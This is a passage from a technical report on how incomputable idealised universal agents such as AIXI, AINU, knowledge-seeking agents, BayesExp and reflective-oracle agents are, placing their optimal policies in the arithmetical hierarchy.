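where ν is the environment from Theorem 24. A machine for this mixture reads one or two extra bits. After 00 it runs the old machine's programs as they stand, after 01 it runs them with the swap, and after 1 it generates ν. (If the weights must be exactly proportional to 2^(−K), we can list each environment next to its swapped copy and give the two programs of equal length. The symmetry then still holds exactly.)

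Consider a history with n ones, a zero and no reward so far. The first two terms of ξ′ contribute equally to the values of α and β. In ν, no later action affects the rewards, so the agent can choose its later actions entirely for the sake of the other two terms. This means that the contributions simply add up:

V∗(ξ′, hα) − V∗(ξ′, hβ) = (updated weight of ν) · [V∗(ν, hα) − V∗(ν, hβ)]

The updated weight is positive because ν gives this history probability 2^(−n−1). So AIXI for the new machine prefers α, prefers β or faces a tie in exactly the same cases as AINU does for ν alone. If AIXI breaks ties in favor of α, its choice again reveals whether the n-th program halts on every input, so this version of AIXI is not limit computable.

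The loophole from Theorem 24 remains, because a policy that prefers β at these histories need not compute any answer. To close it, we need an environment in which the only right answer is α for some n and β for others.

Let P be the set of all n for which the n-th program with a halting oracle outputs 0 on input n, and let Q be the set of all n for which it outputs 1. The two sets don't overlap, and by Post's theorem both are Σ⁰₂. No limit computable rule answers α for every n in P and β for every n in Q, whatever it answers for other n. If there were such a rule, then by the limit lemma a program with a halting oracle could compute it. We could then write an oracle program that outputs 1 when the rule's answer for its input is α, and 0 when the answer is β. Let m be the number of that program. If the rule answers α for m, the program outputs 1 on input m, so m is in Q and the answer should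 have been β. If the rule answers β for m, the program outputs 0, so m is in P and the answer should have been α.

We now change what happens in ν after the agent chooses. Since P is Σ⁰₂, n is in P exactly when some number i passes a test for every k. We call such an i a witness for P, and define witnesses for Q the same way. As before, the environment draws a hidden number i with probability 2^(−i−1). If the agent takes α, the environment searches for a k that rules out i as a witness for Q. If it finds one, the agent gets reward 1 forever; otherwise, no further percept arrives. If the agent takes β, the same happens with P in place of Q.

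Action α is then worth 1 unless Q has a witness, and β is worth 1 unless P has one:

| | Value of α in ν | Value of β in ν | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is in P | 1 | less than 1 | α only |
| n is in Q | less than 1 | 1 | β only |
| n is in neither | 1 | 1 | either |

The new ν is lower semicomputable, because each successful search only adds probability. When the mixture ξ′ includes ν, every optimal policy takes α for each n in P and β for each n in Q. By the argument about m, no such policy is limit computable. So there is a universal machine for which AIXI is not limit computable, however it breaks ties, and Δ⁰₃ is the lowest possible level for this machine.

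The proof assumes two actions, but it extends to more if we average over all rotations of the action list instead of swapping α and β, and let all other actions end the environment ν without reward.

It also holds if optimality only requires maximising value at the start. Wyeth and Hutter remark that such a policy stays optimal later except with probability 0. While the environment shows n ones and a zero, the policy produces a history that has positive probability under ξ′, so the policy must still choose correctly there. If the policy were limit computable, a program with a halting oracle could compute the history and then the choice, which leads to the same contradiction.

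This is consistent with the existence of limit computable ε-optimal policies. When n is in P, the advantage of α over β can be as small as the probability of drawing one particular witness times the updated weight of ν. An ε-optimal agent can ignore advantages smaller than ε.

The same construction works one level down for AIMU, for which Leike and Hutter list no lower bound. It now uses ordinary programs instead of oracle programs, and both actions normally give reward 1 at every step after the choice. If the n-th program, run on n, outputs 1 after exactly k steps, α gives reward 0 at the k-th step. If it outputs 0 after exactly k steps, β gives reward 0 at that step. This environment is computable and never stops. Provided every step has a positive discount weight, a computable optimal policy would have to choose α whenever the output is 0 and β whenever it is 1, and the argument about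 m rules out such a policy too. So exact AIMU can be incomputable even though its values are computable.

It remains open whether exact AIXI is at Δ⁰₂ or Δ⁰₃ for universal machines in general. If a machine produced only finitely many ties, AIXI would be at Δ⁰₂ for that machine, but the swap only shows how to create ties. Removing them is harder because the weights must stay lower semicomputable, and a small change that breaks a tie after one history may create another tie after a different history.

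## Which changes to the definition make AIXI more or less incomputable?

The levels given so far all assume the recursive value V, which counts every reward an agent receives before its environment stops. Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI for an unlimited future used the iterative value W instead. Under W, the upper bounds for AINU and AIXI are one level higher, because W depends on whether the environment will ever stop.

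### A value that counts only endless histories

Let t be the next step after history h, and let rₖ be the reward at step k. With π choosing the actions and the inner sums running over all possible percept sequences, the two values are:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₖ Σ ν(eₜ…eₖ | h) · γ(k) · rₖ

W(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · limit, as m grows, of Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h) · [γ(t) · rₜ + … + γ(m) · rₘ]

V multiplies the reward at step k by the probability of reaching step k, whereas W multiplies it by the probability of reaching step m, as m grows without limit. W therefore counts the reward only if the environment never stops afterwards. AIMU's environment is a measure, which never stops, so V and W agree for AIMU.

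Leike and Hutter explain W as the natural extension of the minimax search used in game-playing programs. That search adds up the rewards along each path to the bottom of a tree, then works back to the top. This causes no problems as long as every path reaches the bottom.

In their Proposition 27, an agent chooses once between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops. Action β gives a reward of ε, and then the environment continues forever with reward 0. If γ(t) is 2⁻ᵗ, V is 1/2 for α and ε/2 for β. W is also ε/2 for β but 0 for α, so an agent that maximises W takes β even if ε is a millionth.

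W treats a stop as cancelling the rewards that came before it. This isn't quite the same as conditioning on surviving forever, which is how Leike and Hutter describe W. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and leaves a 10% chance of survival, while another gives 0.5 and is safe. An agent that conditioned on survival would choose the first, but W values the first at only a fifth of the second.

W can also make an agent abandon its plan. Let γ(t) be 2⁻ᵗ, and let the first step always give a reward of 1. At the second step, the agent can play safe and get no further reward, or it can gamble. If it gambles, the environment either stops at once or gives a reward of 1 at that step and 0 forever after, with equal probability. At the start, the agent plans to play safe, because that plan is worth 1/2 and a plan to gamble is worth ½ · (½ + ¼) = 3/8. At the second step, the first reward no longer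 appears in the formula, so the agent gambles, because gambling is now worth 1/4 and playing safe is worth 0.

No single policy has the highest W after both histories, so a policy that is optimal after every history need not exist. Leike and Hutter assume that one does, but their results still make sense if "iterative AIXI" means the agent that, after each history h, takes an action a with the highest W∗(ξ, ha). An ε-optimal version takes an action whose value is within ε of the highest.

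The meanings of the letters V and W differ between the original papers. In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter write V for the iterative value and W for the recursive one. The 2017 version, which appeared in a journal in 2018, swaps the letters, as does Leike's thesis. The proof of Proposition 27 in the 2017 version mistakenly has V instead of W.

### Why W is harder to approximate

The Δ⁰₂ bound for V∗ relied on a search whose total only rises as it looks further ahead. This property fails for W, as Wyeth and Hutter show with an example in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the environment before giving the reward.

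| Search depth | Always action 1 (V and W) | Always action 2, V | Always action 2, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.656 | 0.219 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

The estimate of W rises when the search finds new rewards and falls when it finds that histories end. Discounting lets an agent using V ignore everything beyond its effective horizon, but it doesn't limit the fall in W, because a history that ends at the millionth step loses even the reward from its first step.

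We can, however, approximate W∗ from above with a halting oracle. At search depth m, we score each surviving history by adding the rewards it has collected so far to all the remaining discount weight, as if every later reward were 1. Let Uₘ be the highest expected score that any policy can achieve. Increasing m by one replaces an assumed reward of 1 with the actual reward and drops the histories that end at that step, so Uₘ never rises. The remaining discount weight shrinks to zero, so Uₘ has the same limit as the search for W∗.

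A program with a halting oracle can compute each Uₘ to any precision, along with the probability of h and the total Γₜ that it must divide by. It can therefore produce decreasing approximations that converge to W∗, so W∗ is Π⁰₂, like the measure mixture M̄. Leike and Hutter prove the same bound in Lemma 28 by counting quantifiers, after Manlio Valenti pointed out a problem in an earlier version of their proof.

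Every Π⁰₂ function is also Δ⁰₃, so by Theorem 17 the exactly optimal policy is Δ⁰₄, and by Theorem 20 the ε-optimal one is Δ⁰₃. A program with a halting oracle can now compute approximations that converge to the values, but it can't bound their error. An ordinary program was in the same position under V.

| Agent, under W | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ |
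| AINU | Δ⁰₄; Σ⁰₃-hard for some environment | Δ⁰₃; Π⁰₂-hard for some environment |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₄; Π⁰₂-hard for some universal machine | Δ⁰₃; Π⁰₂-hard for some universal machine |

### Rewards that depend on endless checks

The lower bounds under W use environments that keep giving reward only as long as a series of checks succeeds. Theorem 31, the result for ε-optimal AIXI, uses the environment from Theorem 25 with one change. As before, ν copies ξ until the agent has seen n ones and a zero, after which action α gives reward 1/2 forever. If the agent takes β, the environment now runs the n-th program on one input after another and gives reward 1 each time the program halts.

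If the program halts on every input, β is worth 1 in ν. If it fails to halt on some input, the rewards stop there, and the earlier ones add no value under W, so β is worth 0. As in the calculation for Theorem 25, the better action's value is higher by at least 1/5 in the mixture ½ν + ⅛ξ. Every ε-optimal policy with ε below 1/5 therefore reveals whether the n-th program halts on every input, which is a Π⁰₂-complete question. So no such policy is limit computable, and Δ⁰₃ is the lowest possible level for this machine.

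Under V, the same β would have a value of almost 1 in ν if the program first got stuck on the millionth input. The agent could take β without knowing whether the rewards would ever end.

Theorem 30 shows that exact iterative AINU can be Σ⁰₃-hard. A suitable reduction uses the Σ⁰₃-complete question of whether the n-th program halts on all but finitely many inputs. After n ones and a zero, the environment draws a hidden number i with probability 2^(−i−1). Action α always gives reward 0. Action β gives reward 1 each time the n-th program halts on the next of the inputs i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on. Under W, β has value greater than 0 exactly when the program halts on every input from some i onwards, so an agent that prefers α in ties takes β only in that case. As in Theorem 24, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties, because the computable policy of always taking β is also optimal.

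For exact iterative AIXI, Leike and Hutter leave a gap between the upper bound Δ⁰₄ and Π⁰₂-hardness. The construction that put exact AIXI outside Δ⁰₂ under V closes this gap for some machines. Let P be the set of all n for which the n-th program, given an oracle for a Σ⁰₂-complete problem, outputs 0 on input n, and let Q be the set of all n for which it outputs 1. Both sets are Σ⁰₃, and no Δ⁰₃ rule answers α for every n in P and β for every n in Q.

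Let α give a reward of 1 for as long as a hidden number i keeps passing the tests for a witness that n is in P, and let β do the same for Q. Under W, α has positive value exactly when n is in P, and β has positive value exactly when n is in Q. If we mix this environment with ξ and its swapped copy, as before, iterative AIXI for the new machine must make the same choices, so it is outside Δ⁰₃ however it breaks ties.

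### A fixed lifetime

The extra level disappears if the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and the search stops at step m. A program can then approximate the numerator of W∗ from below, so W∗ is limit computable. The upper bounds that Leike and Hutter listed for such agents in 2015 are therefore the same as those under V.

Setting the discount weights to zero after step m isn't enough, because the formula for W would still take the limit over ever longer histories. A reward at the first step would therefore depend on whether the environment continued forever after the agent's lifetime. Leike and Hutter's 2015 definition keeps this limit, but their proof stops the search at step m.

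A short lifetime lowers the level in the arithmetical hierarchy but doesn't remove the odd preferences. With a lifetime of two steps, W still assigns a value of 0 to the action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment.

### Rewards below zero

Changing the sign of the rewards affects AIXI's choices much more than its level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Adding the same number to every reward changes no decision if the environment is a measure, but it can if the environment may stop, because stopping is always worth 0. In the example with the risky action, always taking action 1 was the better policy. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1 unless the environment stops. Always taking action 2 is now the better policy, because the environment soon stops and the policy is worth −1/3, compared with −2 for always taking action 1.

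*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for an agent that knows its environment. The paper calls the agent AIμ, but it is an AINU in this report's terms because the environment may stop. The paper models stopping as moving to a death state that gives reward 0 forever. If rewards are nonnegative and some available action has nonzero value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

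Despite this reversal, V∗ remains limit computable, as it does for any rewards between −1 and 1, so the upper bounds for policies don't change. For W∗, rewards between −1 and 0 reverse the argument with Uₘ. The program now sets every later reward to −1, so its estimates increase, and W∗ is Σ⁰₂ instead of Π⁰₂. W∗ is therefore still Δ⁰₃, and the upper bounds for iterative policies don't change either.

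A designer could also give the death state some other reward c. That is equivalent to subtracting c from every reward, computing V, and adding c back, so it can change the agent's choices but not the upper bounds.

Adding a death state turns a leaky environment into a proper measure, but doesn't always make it computable. The death state receives whatever probability the ordinary percepts leave over, and in general a program can only approach that amount in the limit. If the new environment were also lower semicomputable, it would be computable, and AINU would drop to AIMU's level.

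### Environments that predict one step at a time

So far, an environment has been a lower semicomputable function that gives the probability of a whole sequence of percepts. Leike and Hutter mention an alternative in which the function gives the probability of the next percept after each history, and is still lower semicomputable. Multiplying these probabilities gives lower semicomputable probabilities for whole sequences, so every environment under the alternative definition is also one under the original. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the converse is false. For example, the universal prior M is lower semicomputable on whole strings, but its conditional probabilities for the next bit are not lower semicomputable.

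The narrower class makes values easier to approximate because a search from history h can use the next-percept probabilities directly, without dividing by the probability of h. If Γₜ is computable, a program can therefore approximate V∗(ν, h) from below after every history, not just at the start.

Policies don't become easier to compute in the same way. Choosing an action still means comparing two numbers that are approximated from below, and the environment from Theorem 24 already has lower semicomputable next-percept probabilities. Leike and Hutter therefore say that the change doesn't affect the computability of AINU.

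They add that it does matter for AIXI, because the mixture ξ is no longer lower semicomputable. This holds for its next-percept probabilities. If a program could approximate them from below, the construction that Leike and Hutter credit to Sterkenburg would produce a computable sequence that ξ never learns to predict, even though ξ gives that sequence a positive weight. So ξ is no longer one of the environments it mixes over.

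However, the probabilities that ξ gives to whole sequences are still lower semicomputable, since they are a weighted sum of the sequence probabilities of the listed environments. The upper bounds for V∗ and W∗ need only this property, so AIXI's upper bounds still hold even though ξ no longer belongs to its own class. We could keep ξ in the class by averaging the next-percept probabilities with fixed weights, but such a mixture would never learn, because learning means updating the weights, which requires division.

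### Treating lost probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also examine treating lost probability as a missing prediction instead of the agent's death. The lost probability could then belong to any continuation of the history. Each way of distributing it gives an ordinary probability measure, and the set of all these measures is called the core. An agent can rank policies by their lowest expected utility under any measure in the core.

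This worst case equals the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a nonnegative utility function u and a semimeasure ν, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to the outcomes with utility at least b.

Suppose a source prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin tosses forever. The utility is 1 if the first bit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Each value of the first bit has a guaranteed probability of 1/4, and the other half of the probability is lost. Every sequence has a utility of at least 0.2, which contributes 0.2 to the integral. The additional 0.8 requires a first bit of 1, which has a guaranteed probability of 1/4, so it contributes another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Assigning the whole lost half to the worse bit gives the same answer: ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.2 = 0.4.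 If the source's silence counted as death with utility 0, the value would be 0.3.

When the utility is the discounted sum of rewards, the Choquet integral equals V if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative values (Theorem 11). The worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, as if the environment had stopped.

The condition that 0 is a possible reward matters because it can change which policy is best. In the example with the risky action, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation after a stop gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 then has a Choquet value of 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is higher than the value of always taking action 1, still 1.

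The new reading also allows utility functions that don't come from rewards. By Theorem 16, if the utility function is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the environment is lower semicomputable, then the optimal Choquet value is also lower semicomputable. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Without it, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent can act only once and gets 1 − 1/t for acting at step t, it should act eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

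In the proof, the program pessimistically assigns all the probability it hasn't yet located to the worst continuation at each stage. When it later finds where some of that probability belongs, the total can only rise. The program can also approximate the worst utility from below for any finite history. If every continuation's utility exceeds some number q by a fixed margin, the program can confirm this after checking finitely many cases. This follows from Kőnig's lemma, a standard result about trees with finitely many branches at each node.

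If each finite history has its own utility of death, the total may instead fall when an environment that seemed to stop turns out to continue to something worse than death. The value is then not lower semicomputable in general, but it is still limit computable if a program can compute the utilities to any precision, since a halting oracle is enough to compute the lost probabilities.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An optimist would assign the lost probability to the best continuation. If a program can compute the utility to any precision, the optimist's value can be approximated from above instead. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

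Theorem 16 applies only before the agent has observed anything, because updating on a history h often destroys lower semicomputability. Updating requires dividing by the probability of h, but this probability is the same for every action, so the agent can skip the division and maximise only the part of the integral that comes from histories beginning with h. However, it must then compare two numbers that a program can approximate only from below, as under V.

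Wyeth and Hutter's result puts the value at a lower level of the arithmetical hierarchy, but it doesn't improve the bound for the policy. Leike and Hutter needed only limit computable values to show that ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable.

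## How incomputable are other universal agents?

An ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable, but it can fail because it explores too little. It may never learn what the actions it avoids would have led to, so a bad prior can keep it away from good actions forever. Some researchers have designed universal agents that seek out information instead. Others have designed agents that can reason about opponents as powerful as themselves. AIXI generally can't do this, because an environment that contains another AIXI is too incomputable to be one of its hypotheses.

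### Agents that seek information

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and act only to learn. The entropy-seeking agent prefers percepts that are hard to predict. After a history h whose next step is t, it maximises

V_ent(π, h) = − Σₑ ξnorm(e | h) · log₂ ξnorm(e | h)

Here e runs over all sequences of percepts from step t to a last step m, and π chooses the actions. ξnorm is the mixture ξ after Solomonoff's normalisation. The information-seeking agent maximises the number of bits it expects to learn about which environment it is in:

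V_inf(π, h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σₑ ν(e | h) · log₂ (ν(e | h) / ξnorm(e | h))

The updated weight w(ν | h) is w(ν) · ν(h) / ξnorm(h), and the logarithm measures how strongly e counts in favour of ν.

Suppose an agent is unsure about one yes-or-no fact and considers both answers equally likely. Action α shows one of four symbols uniformly at random, whatever the fact is, and action β reveals the fact. The entropy of the observation is 2 bits for α and 1 bit for β, so the entropy-seeking agent keeps choosing α. The expected information gain is 0 bits for α and 1 bit for β, so the information-seeking agent chooses β.

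An example from Leike and Hutter shows that normalisation matters here. In one environment, action α produces percept 0 with probability 0.1, and in another it produces percept 1 with probability 0.1. In both, action β produces percept 0 with probability 0.5. If no percept is produced, the environment stops. If both environments have weight 1/2 and we use the unnormalised ξ in the entropy formula, α scores 0.43 and β scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the action from which it learns nothing. With ξnorm, α scores 1 and β scores 0.

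For a fixed history and a finite m, both values are limit computable. Leike and Hutter derive this from the rules for arithmetic on limit computable numbers, which also cover logarithms. These rules are enough for the entropy, which is a finite sum. The information formula also sums over infinitely many environments, and an infinite sum of limit computable numbers need not be limit computable. This sum is limit computable because a program with a halting oracle can approximate it using finitely many environments. The program can compute ξ(h) and the contributions of the first n environments to it, so it can find an n beyond which the remaining environments have almost no weight. For a given h and m, each environment's information term stays within fixed bounds, so the program can ignore the remaining environments.

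The levels of the policies then follow as they did for AIXI. Up to step m there are finitely many plans, each specifying an action after every possible sequence of percepts. Comparing the plans' values exactly gives exact agents in Δ⁰₃, and applying the margin rule to whole plans gives ε-optimal agents that are limit computable. If m moves forward as t grows, an agent may later revise its plan, and "optimal" then means that the plan was best when the agent made it. Nobody has proved matching lower bounds, though Leike and Hutter expect that Δ⁰₃ can't be improved for the exact agents.

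### Looking ahead forever

The proof fails if m grows without limit. The bound for AIXI's V∗ relied on a total that only rises as the search extends further ahead, but Leike and Hutter point out that entropy can fall. The term −p · log₂ p is 0.5 when p is 1/2 and 0.14 when p is 0.9, and in a deterministic environment the probability that ξnorm gives to the true next percept approaches 1. They therefore treat the infinite-horizon value as a limit of limit computable values, which places it in Δ⁰₃ and raises both policies by one level.

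Leike and Hutter give no formula for discounting these values. Weighting the entropy of the percept at step k, or the information expected from it, by γ(k) is a natural choice, and it removes the extra level. If there are N possible percepts, each contributes at most log₂ N bits, so everything after step m changes the value by at most Γₘ₊₁ · log₂ N. The value is then limit computable by the argument that covered negative rewards, which works whether or not the total rises.

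| Horizon of the knowledge-seeking agent | Exact policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Infinite, Leike and Hutter's general bound | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Infinite, with each percept discounted separately | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

### Alternating between exploring and exploiting

An agent that only seeks information never uses what it learns. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in a 2013 thesis, combines an information-seeking agent with AIXI. It uses a tolerance εₜ that shrinks towards 0, and the effective horizon Hₜ(εₜ), the number of steps after which only a share εₜ of the discount weight remains. At step t it does the following:

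1. Work out the most information that any plan can expect to gain within the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
2. If this is more than εₜ, follow the best information-seeking plan for Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
3. Otherwise, take one step of AIXI's policy.
4. Start again from the new history.

Unlike AIXI, BayesExp is guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal, which Lattimore proved on the condition that the effective horizon grows slowly enough. Weak asymptotic optimality means that in every computable environment, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value, averaged over the first t steps, tends to 0 with probability 1 as t grows.

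BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies for both exploring and exploiting, so Leike and Hutter can place it only at Δ⁰₃, and they expect that it isn't limit computable. Their Theorem 39 gives a limit computable agent with the same guarantee. It replaces AIXI's policy at step t with one that is 2⁻ᵗ-optimal, and the information-seeking plan with one that is within εₜ/2 of the best. The theorem requires a computable sequence of tolerances εₜ that never increases, tends to 0 and satisfies

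Hₜ(εₜ) / (t · εₜ) → 0

This condition keeps exploration rare. An exploration phase that begins at step t lasts Hₜ(εₜ) steps and is expected to yield more than εₜ/2 bits. If the agent can learn at most B bits in total, it can fit in at most roughly 2B/εₜ phases by step t, which take 2B · Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ steps. Under the condition, the fraction of the first t steps spent exploring goes to zero as t grows.

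With γ(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, the tolerance εₜ = 1/√t works. At step 10,000 the tolerance is 0.01, the horizon is 7 steps and the ratio is 0.07. At step 1,000,000 the horizon is 10 steps and the ratio is 0.01. With γ(t) = 1/(t(t+1)), no choice of tolerances works, because the horizon grows in proportion to t. Lattimore showed that unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than t, no policy at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy is weakly asymptotically optimal.

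The proof of Theorem 39 has a small gap, because a program's guesses about the test in step 2 may never settle if the available information is exactly εₜ. An approximate test closes this gap. A program with a halting oracle can estimate the available information to within εₜ/4 and explore if the estimate exceeds εₜ. If it also picks a plan within εₜ/4 of the best, each exploration phase is still expected to yield more than εₜ/2 bits, and the agent exploits only when at most 1.25 · εₜ bits are available. By the limit lemma, the resulting policy is limit computable.

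### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

The agents discussed so far learn about environments that are simpler than they are. Giving both agent and environment a halting oracle doesn't change this, because the diagonal argument applies again. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, let an agent and its environment be equally powerful.

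A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T can toss coins, and it can also put questions to the same oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, impose two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers "no".

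In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with some fixed probability. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer "yes" for p below 0.3 and "no" for p above 0.5, but it may give either answer or randomize for p in between.

Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", T would always output 0, and the second condition would require a "no". Always answering "no" fails in the same way. The only consistent option is for the oracle to answer "yes" with probability 1/2, because T then outputs each bit with probability 1/2 and neither condition applies.

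The same thing happens when an environment is designed to outguess an agent. Suppose the environment makes the same oracle query as the agent and rewards the agent for taking the action that the answer doesn't recommend. The oracle draws a separate random answer for each of them, so the environment's answer doesn't reveal which action the agent will take. If the agent favoured one action, the environment's answer would favour it too, and the other action would have the higher expected reward. The only consistent outcome is that the agent takes each action with probability 1/2. Both actions then have the same value, so the agent is optimal.

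### Why reflective oracles can be limit computable

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities, even to within 1/3. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program that estimates how likely the oracle is to answer "yes" when asked whether this same program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The program outputs 0 if "yes" is likelier and 1 otherwise. Since it always produces the same output, the oracle must give the correct answer with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to determine that answer, so the program's output would make the answer wrong, which is a contradiction.

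Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit computable. They list all possible questions in order. A partial oracle of level k gives each of the first k questions a probability of "yes" that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A program can test a partial oracle by running the programs in those questions for k steps each, with the partial oracle supplying the answers. The test allows a margin for rounding and treats a run as having no output if it takes more than k steps or queries the oracle on a question after the first k. A partial oracle fails if the results break either of the two conditions.

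The program then searches for longer and longer partial oracles that pass. When it extends one from level k to level k + 1, it may change the earlier probabilities by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries another partial oracle. A complete reflective oracle exists by a fixed-point theorem, and rounding its answers gives a partial oracle that passes at every level, so the search can always continue. Because each level has only finitely many options, the search backtracks to each level only finitely often, and the answers converge.

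The resulting oracle is reflective. If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, long enough runs will show it, and from then on only partial oracles that answer "yes" can pass. But nobody can tell when the answers at a given level have become final, because a dead end may appear only much deeper in the search.

A limit computable reflective oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program that uses it could also compute the oracle's answer probabilities, since a halting oracle is enough to compute any limit computable number to a chosen precision. This leads to the contradiction above. Leike and colleagues conclude that reflective oracles aren't halting oracles, by which they mean that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

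Particular reflective oracles can still encode the halting problem. If a program runs forever on every input, neither condition restricts the oracle's answers about it, so the answer for input n could be "yes" exactly when the n-th program halts. Wyeth and colleagues show that however we choose such unrestricted answers, we can complete the rest of the oracle consistently. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit computable, and results about levels of the arithmetical hierarchy depend on choosing a suitable oracle.

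### An exactly optimal agent at Δ⁰₂

A reflective oracle also fills in lost probability. Wyeth and colleagues require that, for each T and x, the oracle's answers switch from "yes" to "no" at a single value of p. They prove that a limit computable oracle of this stricter kind exists for any finite number of output symbols. A program can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of p, then use it as the probability that T outputs 1. This makes every environment that a program with the oracle can generate a measure, and such programs can compute its probabilities to any precision. Leike and colleagues show that this class of environments includes a universal mixture of its own members.

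The optimal values for this mixture are also computable with the oracle, if the discount weights and their totals are computable. For AIMU, whose values are computable too, ties cost the exact policy one more level. Here the oracle can break the ties. For two actions, we can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + V∗(hα) − V∗(hβ))

and ask whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers "yes" if α is better and "no" if β is better. In a tie it may answer at random, which does no harm. So an exactly optimal policy is computable with the oracle, and its action probabilities are limit computable if the oracle is.

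That policy is stochastic, but a deterministic optimal policy exists at the same level. A program with a halting oracle can estimate the original policy's probability of taking α to within 1/4, then choose α if the estimate is at least 1/2 and β otherwise. The original policy always gives the chosen action positive probability, so that action is optimal. By the limit lemma, this deterministic policy is Δ⁰₂.

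For some universal machines, exact AIXI isn't limit computable. The two results are compatible because filling in lost probability changes the environments. In the environment from Theorem 24, action α gives no reward if a certain program fails to halt on a hidden input, so the value of α depends on the answer to a Π⁰₂ question. A reflective oracle replaces the missing percept with one it selects, which may carry a reward of 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* counts this as a drawback, because the oracle distributes the lost probability independently of how simple the programs are.

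### Universal agents that play against each other

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive prior probability to what the others actually do. Players whose priors cover only the computable strategies generally don't meet this condition, because the best response to a mixture of all computable strategies is usually not computable. They can meet it if their priors instead cover the strategies that are computable with a reflective oracle.

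Leike and colleagues show that if the players know the game and it is computable, there are limit computable strategies that are each exactly optimal against the others. These strategies may have to be random. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so the opponent could win every round against a player who chose deterministically.

Players who don't know the game may explore too little, as AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its updated weights, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that there are limit computable strategies of this kind such that, in every computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. The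 prior weights must be computable and sum to 1. With the usual weights 2^(−K), which sum to less than 1, the draw might fail to produce an environment.

The same paper shows that if the oracle is limit computable, the class of environments contains every computable measure and some incomputable ones, and all its members have limit computable predictions. The class lies strictly between Δ⁰₁ and Δ⁰₂. It is an open question whether any incomputable measure belongs to the class for *every* reflective oracle.

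### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of searching through them as AIXI does. It keeps a mixture ζ over policies as well as a mixture over environments, and takes the action that has the highest value if all later actions follow ζ.

Avoiding the search doesn't by itself lower the agent's level. If both mixtures range over lower semicomputable semimeasures, the predictions of ζ are limit computable, like those of M, and so are the values built from them. The agent therefore has the same upper bounds as AIXI, Δ⁰₃ if it must always take the highest-value action and Δ⁰₂ if each action may be slightly worse.

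With a reflective oracle, the exact version of Self-AIXI also drops to Δ⁰₂. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if both mixtures use the same oracle, some Self-AIXI policy is computable with that oracle, and is therefore limit computable for a suitable choice of oracle. This policy also belongs to the class that ζ covers. Catt and colleagues assumed this in their convergence results but gave no example of such a class. Their results also need a further condition, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows can fail for Solomonoff-style priors. Self-AIXI is then not guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour.

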